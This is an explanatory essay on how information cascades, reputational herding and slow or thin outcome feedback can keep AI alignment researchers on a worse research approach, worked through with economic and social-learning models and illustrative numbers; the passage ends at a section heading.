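# How scarce and slow evidence of success prolongs herding in AI alignment research

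## How research cascades form and what could correct them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including future ones stronger than today's, pursue what their developers intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people must be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Definitions still differ. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align. On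 one view, an AI counts as aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Stronger future systems pose a particular problem because nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist yet.

An alignment researcher has to choose an approach to work on. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features for people to interpret. Colleagues can see which one they choose. The research group Arb Research compiled a catalogue of alignment agendas and papers from public information alone, though it acknowledges that it mostly captured work already far enough along to write up. Anyone deciding what to work on next can use such a list to see which approaches have attracted the most researchers.

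Economists speak of herding when people who observe one another's choices end up choosing alike. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives as examples academics who work on a currently "hot" topic and diners who pick a busy restaurant. In the restaurant example, everyone knows that restaurant A is slightly more likely than restaurant B to be the better one, by 51% to 49%. A hundred diners arrive one at a time, each with a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the first diner has the one tip for A and goes there. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels the second's own tip for B, so the 51% decides the matter and the second diner also chooses A. The second diner would have chosen A with any tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. The same reasoning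 applies to every later diner, so all hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

### Two approaches and a queue of researchers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this kind of herding can arise even when neither option has a head start. In research terms, its simplest model has two approaches, A and B, each equally likely at the outset to be the better one. Researchers choose in turn. Each has a private signal, which is whatever that researcher knows or suspects about the approaches before looking at what others chose, such as a failed pilot experiment or a hunch about a gap in an argument. The signal points to the better approach with probability p, which is greater than one half, and one researcher's errors are independent of another's.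 Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. The public belief is the probability that a given approach is better, inferred from the choices and results everyone has seen so far.

In the model, a researcher who is indifferent between options breaks the tie by following their own signal. Banerjee made the same assumption, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of thirty years of this literature.

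By Bayes' rule, each signal for A multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1−p), and each signal for B divides them by the same factor, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With p = 0.7, the factor is 7/3.

Researcher 1 has only a private signal and follows it. Suppose Researcher 1 chooses A. Everyone can then infer that the signal favored A, and the public belief in A rises to 70%. If Researcher 2's signal also favors A, Researcher 2 chooses A. If it favors B, the two signals cancel out, and Researcher 2 chooses B under the tie rule. Either way, others can infer Researcher 2's signal from the choice.

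After two choices of A, the public belief in A is 84%. A private signal for B would lower Researcher 3's own estimate to 70%, which still favours A. Researcher 3 therefore picks A with either signal, and onlookers learn nothing from the choice. Researcher 4 knows this, so starts from the same 84% and also picks A with either signal, as does everyone after that.

| Choices so far | Public belief that A is better | Next choice with a signal for A | Next choice with a signal for B |
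|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | A | B |
| A | 70% | A | B (tie) |
| A, B | 50% | A | B |
| A, A | 84% | A | A |
| A, A, A | 84% | A | A |

A research cascade is a run of choices in which each researcher follows earlier choices regardless of their own private signal. It begins as soon as one approach leads by two choices. If Researchers 1 and 2 choose different approaches, their signals cancel and Researcher 3 is in the same position as Researcher 1.

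A research cascade on the worse approach is a wrong cascade. Two successive researchers both get a correct signal with probability p² and both get a misleading one with probability (1−p)². If their signals conflict, the process starts over. The first pair whose signals agree determines which approach the cascade favors, so the cascade is wrong with probability (1−p)²/(p²+(1−p)²). That is about 16% at p = 0.7 and 31% at p = 0.6. The 1992 paper, in which indifferent people toss a coin, gives about 25% at p = 0.7.

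A 16% error rate is better than the 30% rate of a researcher working alone, so following the crowd makes sense for each individual, but the group does worse than it could. If researchers could see each other's signals as well as their choices, late choosers would almost surely pick the better approach, because evidence would keep accumulating. In a cascade it stops accumulating almost immediately. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate in the survey that, even with very noisy signals, fewer than four people on average act on their own information before a cascade starts. The outcome also depends heavily on the chance order of the signals. Signals that arrive in the order A, A, B, B lead everyone to choose A, while the same four signals in the order B, B, A, A lead everyone to choose B.

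A respected pioneer can make a wrong cascade more likely. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that if everyone knows the first chooser's signal is slightly more accurate than their own, the second chooser defers to the first, and the cascade rests on a single signal. At p = 0.7, this raises the risk of a wrong cascade from 16% to just under 30%.

The cascade model applies less well when scientists explain their reasons in print, because this moves a field towards the case of visible signals, where cascades do not trap anyone. The model therefore fits best where the decisive part of a private signal is hard to put into a paper, as a vague suspicion about a whole line of work may be. It also depends on choices being coarse. The survey explains that people who can finely adjust their actions to match their beliefs generally reveal those beliefs, which allows learning to continue. A researcher's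 choice of one team over another reveals much less. Finally, the model assumes that no signal is ever strong enough to outweigh the crowd. If arbitrarily strong signals sometimes occur, someone eventually receives evidence strong enough to justify departing from the crowd.

### What public evidence does to a cascade

Public belief in the leading approach, A, stays at 84% during a cascade whether two researchers have joined it or two hundred, which makes cascades fragile. If a public result favouring B is exactly as reliable as one private signal, it cancels one of the two signals behind the cascade and lowers public belief in A to 70%. The next researcher with a private signal for B is then at a tie and follows that signal, so choices again reveal private information. Under this tie rule, a weaker result would not be enough. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that a public signal slightly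 weaker than a private one can shatter a cascade, but their proof assumes that people break ties by tossing a coin, which leaves onlookers unsure whether the second person in the queue had a supporting signal.

A result that breaks a cascade does not necessarily reverse it. After the result for B, researchers use their own signals until some approach again leads by two. Suppose no further results appear and p = 0.7. If A is the worse approach, the formula for such a race gives a 59% chance that researchers now settle on B. If A is better and the public result was a fluke, they return to A about 95% of the time. Even mediocre evidence against a popular approach is therefore worth having, because it moves researchers off a worse approach far more often than off a better one.

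Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that people eventually settle into the correct cascade if every choice brings some minimum chance of new, independent public information. In their coin-toss version with p = 0.75, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81% with no public releases, 86% with an average of one release and 98% with an average of ten. They call this only moderate grounds for optimism, because "eventually" may be a long time. How long a wrong cascade lasts depends on when the new information arrives and how good it is.

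For a research field, the evidence that counts is about the ground truth, the fact that research is meant to establish. In alignment, that is whether an approach really helps to align powerful systems. Outcome feedback is publicly visible evidence about the ground truth that comes from trying an approach. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch give a farming example of a possible wrong cascade that corrected itself. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, since it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. It is doubtful that the growers were ever in a cascade, as the yield alone was a good reason to plant, but the correction shows how quick outcome feedback can be, since the villagers could judge the corn as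 soon as they ate it.

Most research gets less direct evidence of success. A field has thin ground truth when each available result provides little information about the ground truth, and slow feedback when results arrive rarely or long after the choices they bear on. A field can have both problems. Researchers may then use a proxy, a measurable result such as a benchmark score or a demonstration, in place of the ground truth. Some tests are more demanding. Researchers can build a model organism, an AI model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and check whether a method finds the flaw. They can also try a research tool on a downstream task, a practical job on which they compare it with simpler alternatives.

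### Crowds that are not cascades

When many researchers work on one approach, they may be right, and for good reasons. Suppose ten researchers choose independently and eight pick A. With p = 0.7, the odds in favour of A are about 161 to 1. If the ten instead choose in sequence, watching each other, and all pick A, the odds are only a little over 5 to 1. The eight-to-two split is much stronger evidence than the unanimous choice, but one can't tell this from a headcount without knowing who was watching whom.

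Rewards can also produce herds. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch list punishment of deviants, benefits from doing what others do, and a preference for conformity as rival explanations of uniform behaviour. Banerjee discusses another, in which people imitate others to look competent to whoever judges them. Jobs, grants and shared software provide similar incentives in research. Someone who joins approach A because the jobs are there may be quite sure that B is better. New evidence for B does little to change that person's choice, which is why the distinction from cascades matters in practice. A herd held together by rewards also becomes harder to break up as it grows, whereas a cascade is equally easy to break whether it has three members or a thousand.

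*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models scientists who run experiments and share the data with their neighbours, but who are also rewarded for acting as their neighbours do. They see far more than each other's choices, yet the reward for conformity generally made the community worse at reaching an accurate consensus, and some networks stayed permanently divided. The paper gives the historical example of Charles Maitland, the physician who oversaw the inoculation of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son against smallpox in Turkey in the early 1700s. Maitland knew that the procedure worked but still hesitated to perform it in front of English colleagues.

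Several of these explanations could apply to alignment at once. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calling safety research a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and says the field has its own training programme, MATS. If such a programme teaches a cohort the same tools, its graduates will cluster on the same approaches without any of them setting aside private evidence to follow the others.

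Popularity alone cannot distinguish these cases, but an experiment with AI agents suggests what could. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had 1,000 agents, all running on the same model, choose which of 114 economics papers to read in full. Half of them saw how often earlier agents in their community had picked each paper. The communities that saw these counts covered 73 papers in total, compared with 90 for those that didn't. Yet the overall rankings hardly differed, so much of the crowding fell on papers that the agents favoured anyway. In a further experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five selections in advance, and the rate at which later agents picked them rose from 14% to 60%. These percentages should not be applied to human researchers, because copies of one model choosing what to read are a poor stand-in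 for people committing years of work. The design is still useful because it used parallel communities and randomly assigned popularity to separate shared taste from an accidental lead.

Alignment research has only one history and no control group to compare it with, so outcome feedback is the most likely way to expose a wrong cascade. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field cannot get the feedback that matters, which is whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, and that research has to aim at proxies. If so, researchers can see what others choose to work on but mostly cannot see the outcomes.

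## How long a wrong cascade lasts when outcomes are late, rare or noisy

A cascade starts within a few choices. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives the average as 2/(1−2p+2p²), or about 3.4 at p = 0.7. The field may then need one or two outcomes to end a wrong cascade, or more than a thousand, depending on how reliable the outcomes are.

### The expected wait

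A small extension of the basic model gives a rough waiting time. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real field.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are easiest to work with because independent pieces of evidence add up. One private signal shifts the log-odds by L = ln(p/(1−p)), or about 0.85 at p = 0.7. A cascade on approach A starts when public belief reaches log-odds of 2L in A's favour, so contrary public evidence that shifts it back by L is enough to make private signals affect choices again.

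Suppose that A is the worse approach, and let one period be one researcher's choice. No outcomes appear for the first d periods. After that, each period brings a public outcome with probability q, and each outcome points to the better approach with probability r, which is greater than one half and known to everyone. An outcome is worth ln(r/(1−r)), for A or against it. To break the cascade, outcomes against A must outnumber outcomes for A by

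k = L / ln(r/(1−r)), rounded up to a whole number.

Each outcome adds one to that lead with probability r and takes one away with probability 1−r, so the lead grows by 2r−1 per outcome on average. Reaching k takes k/(2r−1) outcomes on average, and they arrive once every 1/q periods. The expected wait is

d + k / (q(2r−1)).

The table shows this for p = 0.7. The fourth column is for a field that 100 researchers join each year, where the first outcomes arrive after five years (d = 500) and there is then one outcome for every ten choices (q = 0.1). The last column gives the chance that the same kind of outcome would ever break a cascade on the better approach.

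| Reliability of an outcome, r | Lead needed, k | Expected outcomes before the break | Expected choices before the break | Chance of ever breaking a correct cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 | 513 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.5 | 525 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 15 | 650 | 30% |
| 0.55 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.51 | 22 | 1,100 | 11,500 | 41% |

When outcomes are barely better than chance, with r = ½ + ε, the wait is roughly d + L/(8qε²). Halving ε quadruples the second term. Each outcome then provides half as much evidence, so the lead has to be twice as large, and the outcomes contradict each other more often, so the lead grows half as fast. Small improvements to a very poor test are therefore valuable. Raising r from 0.51 to 0.52 cuts the expected number of outcomes from 1,100 to 275.

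Slow feedback enters the formula through d and q, and thin ground truth through r. Doubling the lag adds d periods to the wait, and halving the frequency of outcomes doubles the wait after they begin. Outcomes that carry almost no information prolong the wait more than either. In the table's example, the lag accounts for 500 of the 525 choices at r = 0.7, so shortening it would help most there. At r = 0.51, the lag accounts for 500 of 11,500 choices, so shortening it would make almost no difference.

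*Learning to Unlearn* (2025) considers another way a wrong cascade could end, in which people with mistaken beliefs can choose to educate themselves. If the cascade has at least some fixed chance of breaking in each period, the expected time until it breaks is at most one divided by that chance. Scarce or noisy outcomes don't guarantee such a minimum chance in every period. At r = 0.55, for example, the first four outcomes cannot break the cascade even if all four go against A.

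Correction times also vary widely around these averages. At r = 0.51, the standard deviation is about 1,660 outcomes, larger than the mean of 1,100, so two fields with identical feedback could correct themselves at very different times.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the time until the cascade first breaks, but the field may then settle on the wrong approach again. If only 59% of breaks lead to the better approach, as in the earlier example, the field needs about 1.7 breaks on average to reach it, and it has to wait for each one.

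The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent of each other and that they compare A with B even though nobody is working on B. Real outcomes may share the same errors or concern only the approach that people chose, and either can make the wait longer.

The assumption that everyone knows r matters too. Suppose outcomes are right 51% of the time but researchers treat them as if they were right 70% of the time. One net contrary outcome then breaks a cascade, so a wrong one lasts 50 outcomes on average instead of 1,100. But the same mistake gives a correct cascade a 96% chance of breaking at some point.

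### The cost of a lag in a growing field

If the same number of researchers enter each year, the number who choose before any correction is at least that intake times the years of lag. With 100 entrants a year and a five-year lag, that is at least 500 researchers. If the first year's intake is 100 and each later intake is 30% larger than the last, the five-year total is about 900.

Some of the 500 researchers would have chosen A, the worse approach, anyway. At p = 0.7, 30% of researchers would choose A based on their private signals alone, so the cascade accounts for the other 70%, or 350 researchers. Their work may still be useful, since skills and software could carry over to whatever replaces A.

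When outcomes are rare or thin, a larger field corrects a wrong cascade sooner, provided each new researcher brings new and independent results. At r = 0.55, the table's field needs 500 choices after the lag, which takes five years at 100 researchers a year and six months at 1,000. Growth does not shorten the lag if the lag depends on something other than effort. In alignment, part of the lag is the wait for the stronger systems on which a method is supposed to work. A field ten times as large waits just as long, and 5,000 researchers choose in the meantime instead of 500.

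### Careers decided before the outcome

We have assumed so far that researchers care only about picking the better approach. But they also need jobs and grants, which committees may have to award before outcomes are known. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how concern for reputation can produce herding by itself. Under certain circumstances, managers copy other managers' investments and ignore their own substantive private information. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for a manager whose career depends on appearing competent.

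*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out the model. Two managers are each either smart or dumb, but neither knows which. Each receives a private signal about whether an investment will pay off. Two smart managers receive the same signal because they are observing parts of the same truth, while a dumb manager's signal is noise. The first manager decides whether to invest, and the second sees that decision before deciding. The result then becomes public, and the labour market judges both managers by the result and by what each of them did.

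Because smart managers think alike in this model, agreement is itself a mark of ability. Suppose half of all managers are smart, success and failure are equally likely, and a smart manager's signal is right 70% of the time. If the market expects the second manager to follow the private signal, it will judge the second manager as follows:

| What the second manager did | Chance the second manager is smart |
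|---|---|
| Agreed with the first, and was right | 64% |
| Agreed with the first, and was wrong | 53% |
| Disagreed with the first, and was right | 47% |
| Disagreed with the first, and was wrong | 20% |

With these numbers, a manager earns a better reputation by being wrong along with others than by being right alone. A second manager whose signal contradicts the first manager's choice thinks success and failure are equally likely. Dissenting would give the second manager an expected reputation of 33%, compared with 58% for copying, so the second manager copies and the choice doesn't reveal the private signal.

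In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the market sees the result before it judges anyone. A committee in a slow field may have to decide before the result is known, so applying the model there extends it. With the same numbers but no result, the committee would put the chance that a researcher is able at 60% if they agreed with a predecessor and 33% if they didn't. Dissenters would get the same 33% whether they later turned out to be right or wrong, and being proved right later doesn't help with a job that has already gone to someone else.

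Alignment researchers could herd even though able ones often disagree with one another. Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding requires the errors of smart managers to be at least partly correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case, where a signal gives managers no information about their own ability. In general, signals do give them some. If an investment already looks likely to succeed, a manager with a discouraging signal has some reason to suspect that the signal is bad, and so has a motive to hide it. With a long enough line of managers, herding is then certain to occur even if their signals are independent. The parallel in research would be an applicant whose doubts about a popular approach look to a committee like poor judgement.

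*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models decision makers in firms and concludes that people with high reputations herd less because they trust their own signals more and have less to lose from a bad outcome. If research careers work the same way, junior researchers, who are choosing an approach for the first time, are the least free to act on their doubts.

Career pressure also delays correction. Suppose researchers in a cascade will leave A only when they are at least 70% sure that B is better, because leaving is risky. Contrary public evidence must then amount to 2L instead of L. The expected number of outcomes rises from 15 to 25 at r = 0.6, and from 1,100 to 2,150 at r = 0.51. At r = 0.9 the number does not change, because a single strong outcome is enough either way.

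### Evidence that researchers keep to themselves

The waiting-time formula includes only outcomes that everyone can see. Researchers also learn from their own work, including failed runs they never write up, and they can change their minds, whereas people in the basic model choose only once. A large field might therefore correct itself quickly.

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models a group whose members each receive a new private signal every period, choose an action, and then see what the others chose. When the signals are normally distributed, a group of any size whose members see only each other's actions eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. A group of 100 learns from at most 4% of its private information.

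A wrong consensus can form by chance in the early periods. Each member then needs strong private evidence before dissenting, and while nobody dissents, everyone takes the silence as further weak support for the consensus. Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's private evidence almost certainly favors the correct action. This is worse than a basic cascade, in which at least some followers have private signals that support the crowd. The consensus eventually breaks, but all the members may have privately held evidence against it for a long time before then.

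Adding people does not help if it only divides the same amount of evidence among more of them. Harel and colleagues also let the group grow while holding the total information in each period constant. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will stick with the first period's majority for any fixed number of periods. In their main example, that majority is right at most about 84% of the time.

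*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) proves that a limit remains even if a planner dictates how everyone behaves, so the problem is not only that self-interested people in the model take no risks to inform others. In a group of any size, with any network, at least one member learns no faster than a fixed rate. For signals that are right with probability p, that rate is (2p−1)·ln(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.75 it is 0.549, compared with 0.144 for someone learning alone. In the long run, the slowest learner's chance of a mistake therefore falls by at most 42% per period, compared with 13% for the solitary learner. Four people who share signals learn faster than the 0.549 limit, at four times 0.144, or 0.576.

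The limit arises because the action most likely to be right is usually the one everyone else is taking, and taking it reveals little about what a person knows. Brandl notes that some members can learn much faster if others sacrifice their own accuracy. Half the group could always act on their latest private signal alone, never improving, while the other half watched them and learned quickly. Rational, self-interested people do not divide up like this. According to Brandl, *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021), by Huang, Strack and Tamuz, showed that in any equilibrium they all learn at the same rate, as long as some chain of observation links everyone to everyone else. The limit on the slowest learner then applies to all of them.

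Like the basic cascade model, these results assume that people see only each other's actions, so they apply most directly to evidence left out of papers. Brandl also considers people who see their neighbours' signals as well as their actions. In that case, the upper limit on learning speed rises in proportion to the size of the largest neighbourhood. If researchers discuss failed experiments only within their own team, the team's size limits how much faster they can learn. Publishing the failures would raise the limit for everyone, even if the experiments didn't improve.

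### Waiting for one very convincing result

If arbitrarily strong private signals sometimes occur, every wrong herd eventually ends, and only a finite number of people ever choose wrongly. But *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) explains that the average of this number can be infinite, because very long wrong herds are not quite rare enough to keep it finite. This happens, for example, when private signals leave people with every degree of confidence from 0 to 100% equally often. The average is finite only if near-conclusive evidence turns up more often than that.

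Hiding some early choices can make a wrong herd less likely. Brandl and colleagues give an example in which ordinary signals are right two times in three and conclusive ones are very rare. If everyone sees every earlier choice, they all follow the first person until a conclusive signal contradicts the herd, and the first person is wrong about 33% of the time. Hiding the first choice from the second person gives later people two independent opinions and lowers the chance of a wrong herd to about 26%.

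Secrecy has a drawback, however, because full visibility lets people recognise a dissenter as someone with unusually strong evidence, as Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) show in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*. They compare groups in which the first few people choose without seeing each other and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. The best size for the isolated group is larger when conclusive evidence is rare and ordinary signals are accurate, and smaller when conclusive evidence is more common. This would favour letting research teams work somewhat independently at first where decisive results are very rare, as long as the teams' ordinary judgement is good.

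Paying people to dissent is another possibility. Brandl and colleagues prove that a standing offer to reward whoever goes against a strong consensus can make the average number of mistakes finite in cases where it would otherwise be infinite. No rule about which past choices to reveal can do this, and neither can any finite budget for rewards. The expected payments can be arbitrarily small, because few people ever have enough contrary evidence to take up the offer. But whoever makes the offer must be able to keep making it indefinitely, with rewards that sometimes come close to the full value of choosing correctly. A funder could imitate this with a permanent commitment to support researchers who leave a dominant approach. The proof relies on somebody occasionally having near-conclusive private evidence, which may hardly ever exist in a field with little ground truth, whatever the reward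 for acting on it.

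## Why visible outcomes do not always end a cascade

In the waiting-time formula, every outcome helps researchers compare the popular approach with its rival. In practice, trying an approach mostly produces evidence about that approach. If everyone works on the popular one, results about it accumulate while the rival stays as uncertain as it was when people stopped considering it. Researchers can therefore see many outcomes and still never discover that the rival is better.

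### A rival that nobody tries

*Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002) extended the basic cascade model by letting people see the results of earlier choices. Its simplest example, adapted to research, has two approaches, Y and Z. Everyone knows that Z yields exactly 1. Y yields either 2 or 0 and initially looks slightly worse than Z. Suppose, for illustration, that Y has a 45% chance of yielding 2, giving it an expected value of 0.9, and that each researcher has a private signal about Y that is right with probability p = 0.7. One encouraging signal raises Y's expected value to about 1.3, making it worth trying.

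If Researcher 1 gets an encouraging signal, Researcher 1 tries Y, everyone sees whether it yields 2 or 0, and all later researchers choose correctly. If the signal is discouraging, Researcher 1 picks Z, and Researcher 2 can infer why. Even if Researcher 2 gets an encouraging signal, it only cancels the discouraging one and returns Y's expected payoff to 0.9, which is less than the 1 that Z yields. Researcher 2 therefore picks Z with either signal, so Researcher 3 learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. Z keeps yielding 1, as everyone knew it would, and nobody ever tries Y. When Y is the better approach, a single misleading signal causes this outcome 30% of the time.

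A Researcher 2 with an encouraging signal would give up only 0.1 on average by trying Y, while each later researcher would gain 0.45 on average from seeing the result. But Researcher 2 receives none of that gain, so has no reason to try Y. As in the basic model, one public signal as reliable as a private one can break the cascade. Here, a single trial of Y would then settle which option is better.

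### Approaches that work tolerably well

Research results are rarely this clear-cut, so Cao and Hirshleifer also consider approaches whose payoffs vary from one attempt to the next. Each approach is either good or poor. In their numerical example, Y succeeds 80% of the time if it is good and 20% if it is poor, while Z succeeds 70% of the time if it is good and 30% if it is poor. Private signals are right 80% of the time about Y and 60% about Z.

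Suppose both approaches are good, which makes Y the better one. Researcher 1 gets a misleading signal about Y, picks Z and succeeds. Researcher 2 infers from this choice that Researcher 1's signal about Y was discouraging, so an encouraging signal of their own would only bring Y's expected success rate back to 50%. Because Z has already succeeded once, its expected rate is about 54% even if Researcher 2's own signal about it is discouraging. Researcher 2 therefore picks Z whatever their own signals, and a wrong cascade begins.

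With these numbers, the cascade now lasts as long as Z's successes outnumber its failures. Z is a good approach that succeeds 70% of the time, so its successes tend to pull further ahead. The chance that failures ever catch up is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, so the cascade has a 57% chance of never breaking. If Z were poor, failures would be certain to catch up eventually, after 2.5 further attempts on average. Visible outcomes therefore move a field away from an approach that fails, but often leave it on one that works tolerably well when a neglected rival would work better.

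Cao and Hirshleifer's Proposition 1 generalises the example. It assumes that people see all earlier choices and payoffs, and that the two approaches never have exactly the same average payoff. It has four parts:

1. As the number of people grows, the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one. If people kept alternating between the approaches, results on both would accumulate until private signals no longer made a difference.
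2. The cascade can be on the worse approach, because people stop using their own signals while they are still unsure which approach is better.
3. A wrong cascade can last forever.
4. If payoffs vary by chance, a cascade can also break without any outside shock, since a long enough run of failures will drive people away from the approach they have been following.

A second proposition extends these results to people who observe earlier payoffs only with noise. The journal version, *Taking the road less traveled* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011), also concludes that people who communicate past payoffs often converge on poor decisions.

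A popular approach can therefore continue to dominate a research field without being the best one, as long as its results are good enough that a newcomer with a hunch about something else still prefers it. The neglected approach has no successes because nobody has tried it, but a newcomer may take the lack of successes as a sign that it doesn't work. In alignment, researchers can rarely tell how well even the popular approaches work, so a neglected approach is even less likely to get a fair comparison.

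Some neglect is sensible, though. Cao and Hirshleifer cite a 1974 model by Michael Rothschild in which a single decision-maker may be right to stop experimenting while still quite unsure which option is better, because further experiments are unlikely to be worthwhile. But they also cite work by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris showing that a group experiments less than would be best for it, since each member ignores what the others could learn. When many researchers choose separately, the field will therefore tend to give up on approaches too early.

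Researchers can still end up in a wrong cascade when they tell each other why they chose as they did. In one of Cao and Hirshleifer's examples, each person learns the private signal of the person immediately ahead, and nobody sees any payoffs. Two matching signals still start a cascade. The next two people can break it if both have contrary signals, because the second then knows of two signals on each side. If they don't break it, nobody later can. At p = 0.7, sharing signals this way lowers the chance of ending in a wrong cascade from 16% to about 9%.

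Fuller conversation would do better if it took no effort. Cao and Hirshleifer also let each person learn everything that the person ahead knows by making a small effort to ask. However small the effort, someone eventually decides that asking isn't worth it and follows the crowd. From then on nobody asks, and information stops being passed on. In research, asking might mean spending an afternoon going through a colleague's failed experiments. The afternoon may be worth little to a researcher who expects to join the popular approach anyway, even if it would be worth a great deal to people who choose later.

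### When early results do harm

Cao and Hirshleifer give an example in which visible results are worse than none. As before, each researcher has a private signal about Y that is right 70% of the time, but nobody has one about Z. Y is equally likely to be worth 2.1 or 0, an average of 1.05, and Z is equally likely to be worth 1.1 or 0.9, an average of 1. Nobody ever sees what Y turns out to be worth, and the example compares letting people see Z's result with hiding it.

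Suppose first that they see no payoffs. If Researcher 1 has an encouraging signal and chooses Y, a cascade on Y starts at once, because a discouraging signal for Researcher 2 would only cancel Researcher 1's signal, leaving Y slightly ahead at 1.05. If Researcher 1 has a discouraging signal and chooses Z, a discouraging signal for Researcher 2 starts a cascade on Z. If Researcher 2's signal is encouraging instead, the two signals cancel, so Researcher 2 chooses Y and Researcher 3 is in the same position as Researcher 1 was.

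Suppose people see Z's payoff immediately. Researcher 1 has a discouraging signal about Y, picks Z and gets 1.1. An encouraging signal would raise Y's expected payoff back to only 1.05, so Researcher 2 picks Z with either signal. One discouraging signal is therefore enough to start a cascade on Z, and the field does no better than a single researcher. If Z pays 0.9 instead, seeing the payoff changes nothing.

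If people see Z's payoff one step late, Researcher 2 has to choose without knowing it, so that choice reveals a second private signal. The table shows the resulting chance that the field settles on the approach with the higher payoff.

| What people see of Z's payoff | If Z pays 1.1 | If Z pays 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| The payoff at once | 70.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
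| The payoff one step late | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

Decisions are as accurate when payoffs are seen after a delay as when they are never seen, and the average payoff is only about 0.001 higher with the delay. Cao and Hirshleifer use this ranking, with delayed payoffs best and immediate payoffs worst, to show that faster feedback can make a group's decisions less accurate.

The loss here is less than three percentage points, and it depends on nobody ever seeing Y's outcome. If people could see it, one trial of Y would show everyone which approach was better. But research could plausibly produce the same pattern on a larger scale. An early success for a safe approach, publicised at once, could stop people from reconsidering a riskier rival. The remedy would be to collect a few independent judgements before publicising the result. A lag of several years would be a poor way to do this, because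 delay helps only while people still act on their own signals, and in these models they stop doing so after a few choices.

### Sharing results more slowly

Zollman (2007) makes a related argument about scientists who repeat their experiments and share data, unlike the people in Cao and Hirshleifer's model, who each choose once. In his computer simulations, a community of scientists was sometimes more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, but it also took longer to reach the right conclusion.

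*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains its model with a medical example. Doctors know that an old drug works half the time, and that a new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor treats a batch of patients with whichever drug seems better, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with. If every doctor returns to the old drug, nobody learns anything more about the new one.

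If all the doctors share their results with each other, one unlucky batch of results can make them all abandon the new drug at the same time. If the doctors instead form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some will probably not hear about the unlucky batch and will keep using the new drug. If the drug is better, their later results can persuade the others to return to it.

Zollman later found that strong initial opinions can help in the same way, by making people slower to abandon an option. But in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman warned against combining strong opinions with limited communication, because together they keep the group divided for too long and it does worse than with either one alone. The group needs variety for long enough to test its options properly, but it also has to agree eventually. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General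 Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* suggests that the same principle explains why noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their behaviour, among other things, can help groups.

The benefit of sharing less depends heavily on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded with probability 0.5 and the better new one with probability 0.501. It takes about 250,000 trials of the new option before this difference is as large as one standard error. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with success rates for the better option from 0.501 to 0.7, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials, and groups of 4 to 100 people. They compared rings, which share less, with fully connected groups, running at least 10,000 simulations per combination. Sharing less improved accuracy only when there were few researchers, small batches and a very small difference between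 the options. When the problem was easier, sharing less only slowed the researchers down.

This objection is weaker for a field with little ground truth, where learning is hard by definition. Alignment could well be in the range where sharing less would help, but nobody has measured whether it is, and a field that restricts communication unnecessarily will learn more slowly for no benefit. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out other ways to help a community with a hard problem. Larger experiments are an obvious one, since the effect depends on small batches. They would help most where researchers can get more evidence about the ground truth itself, and less where all the extra data have the same flaw.

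### What people do in the laboratory

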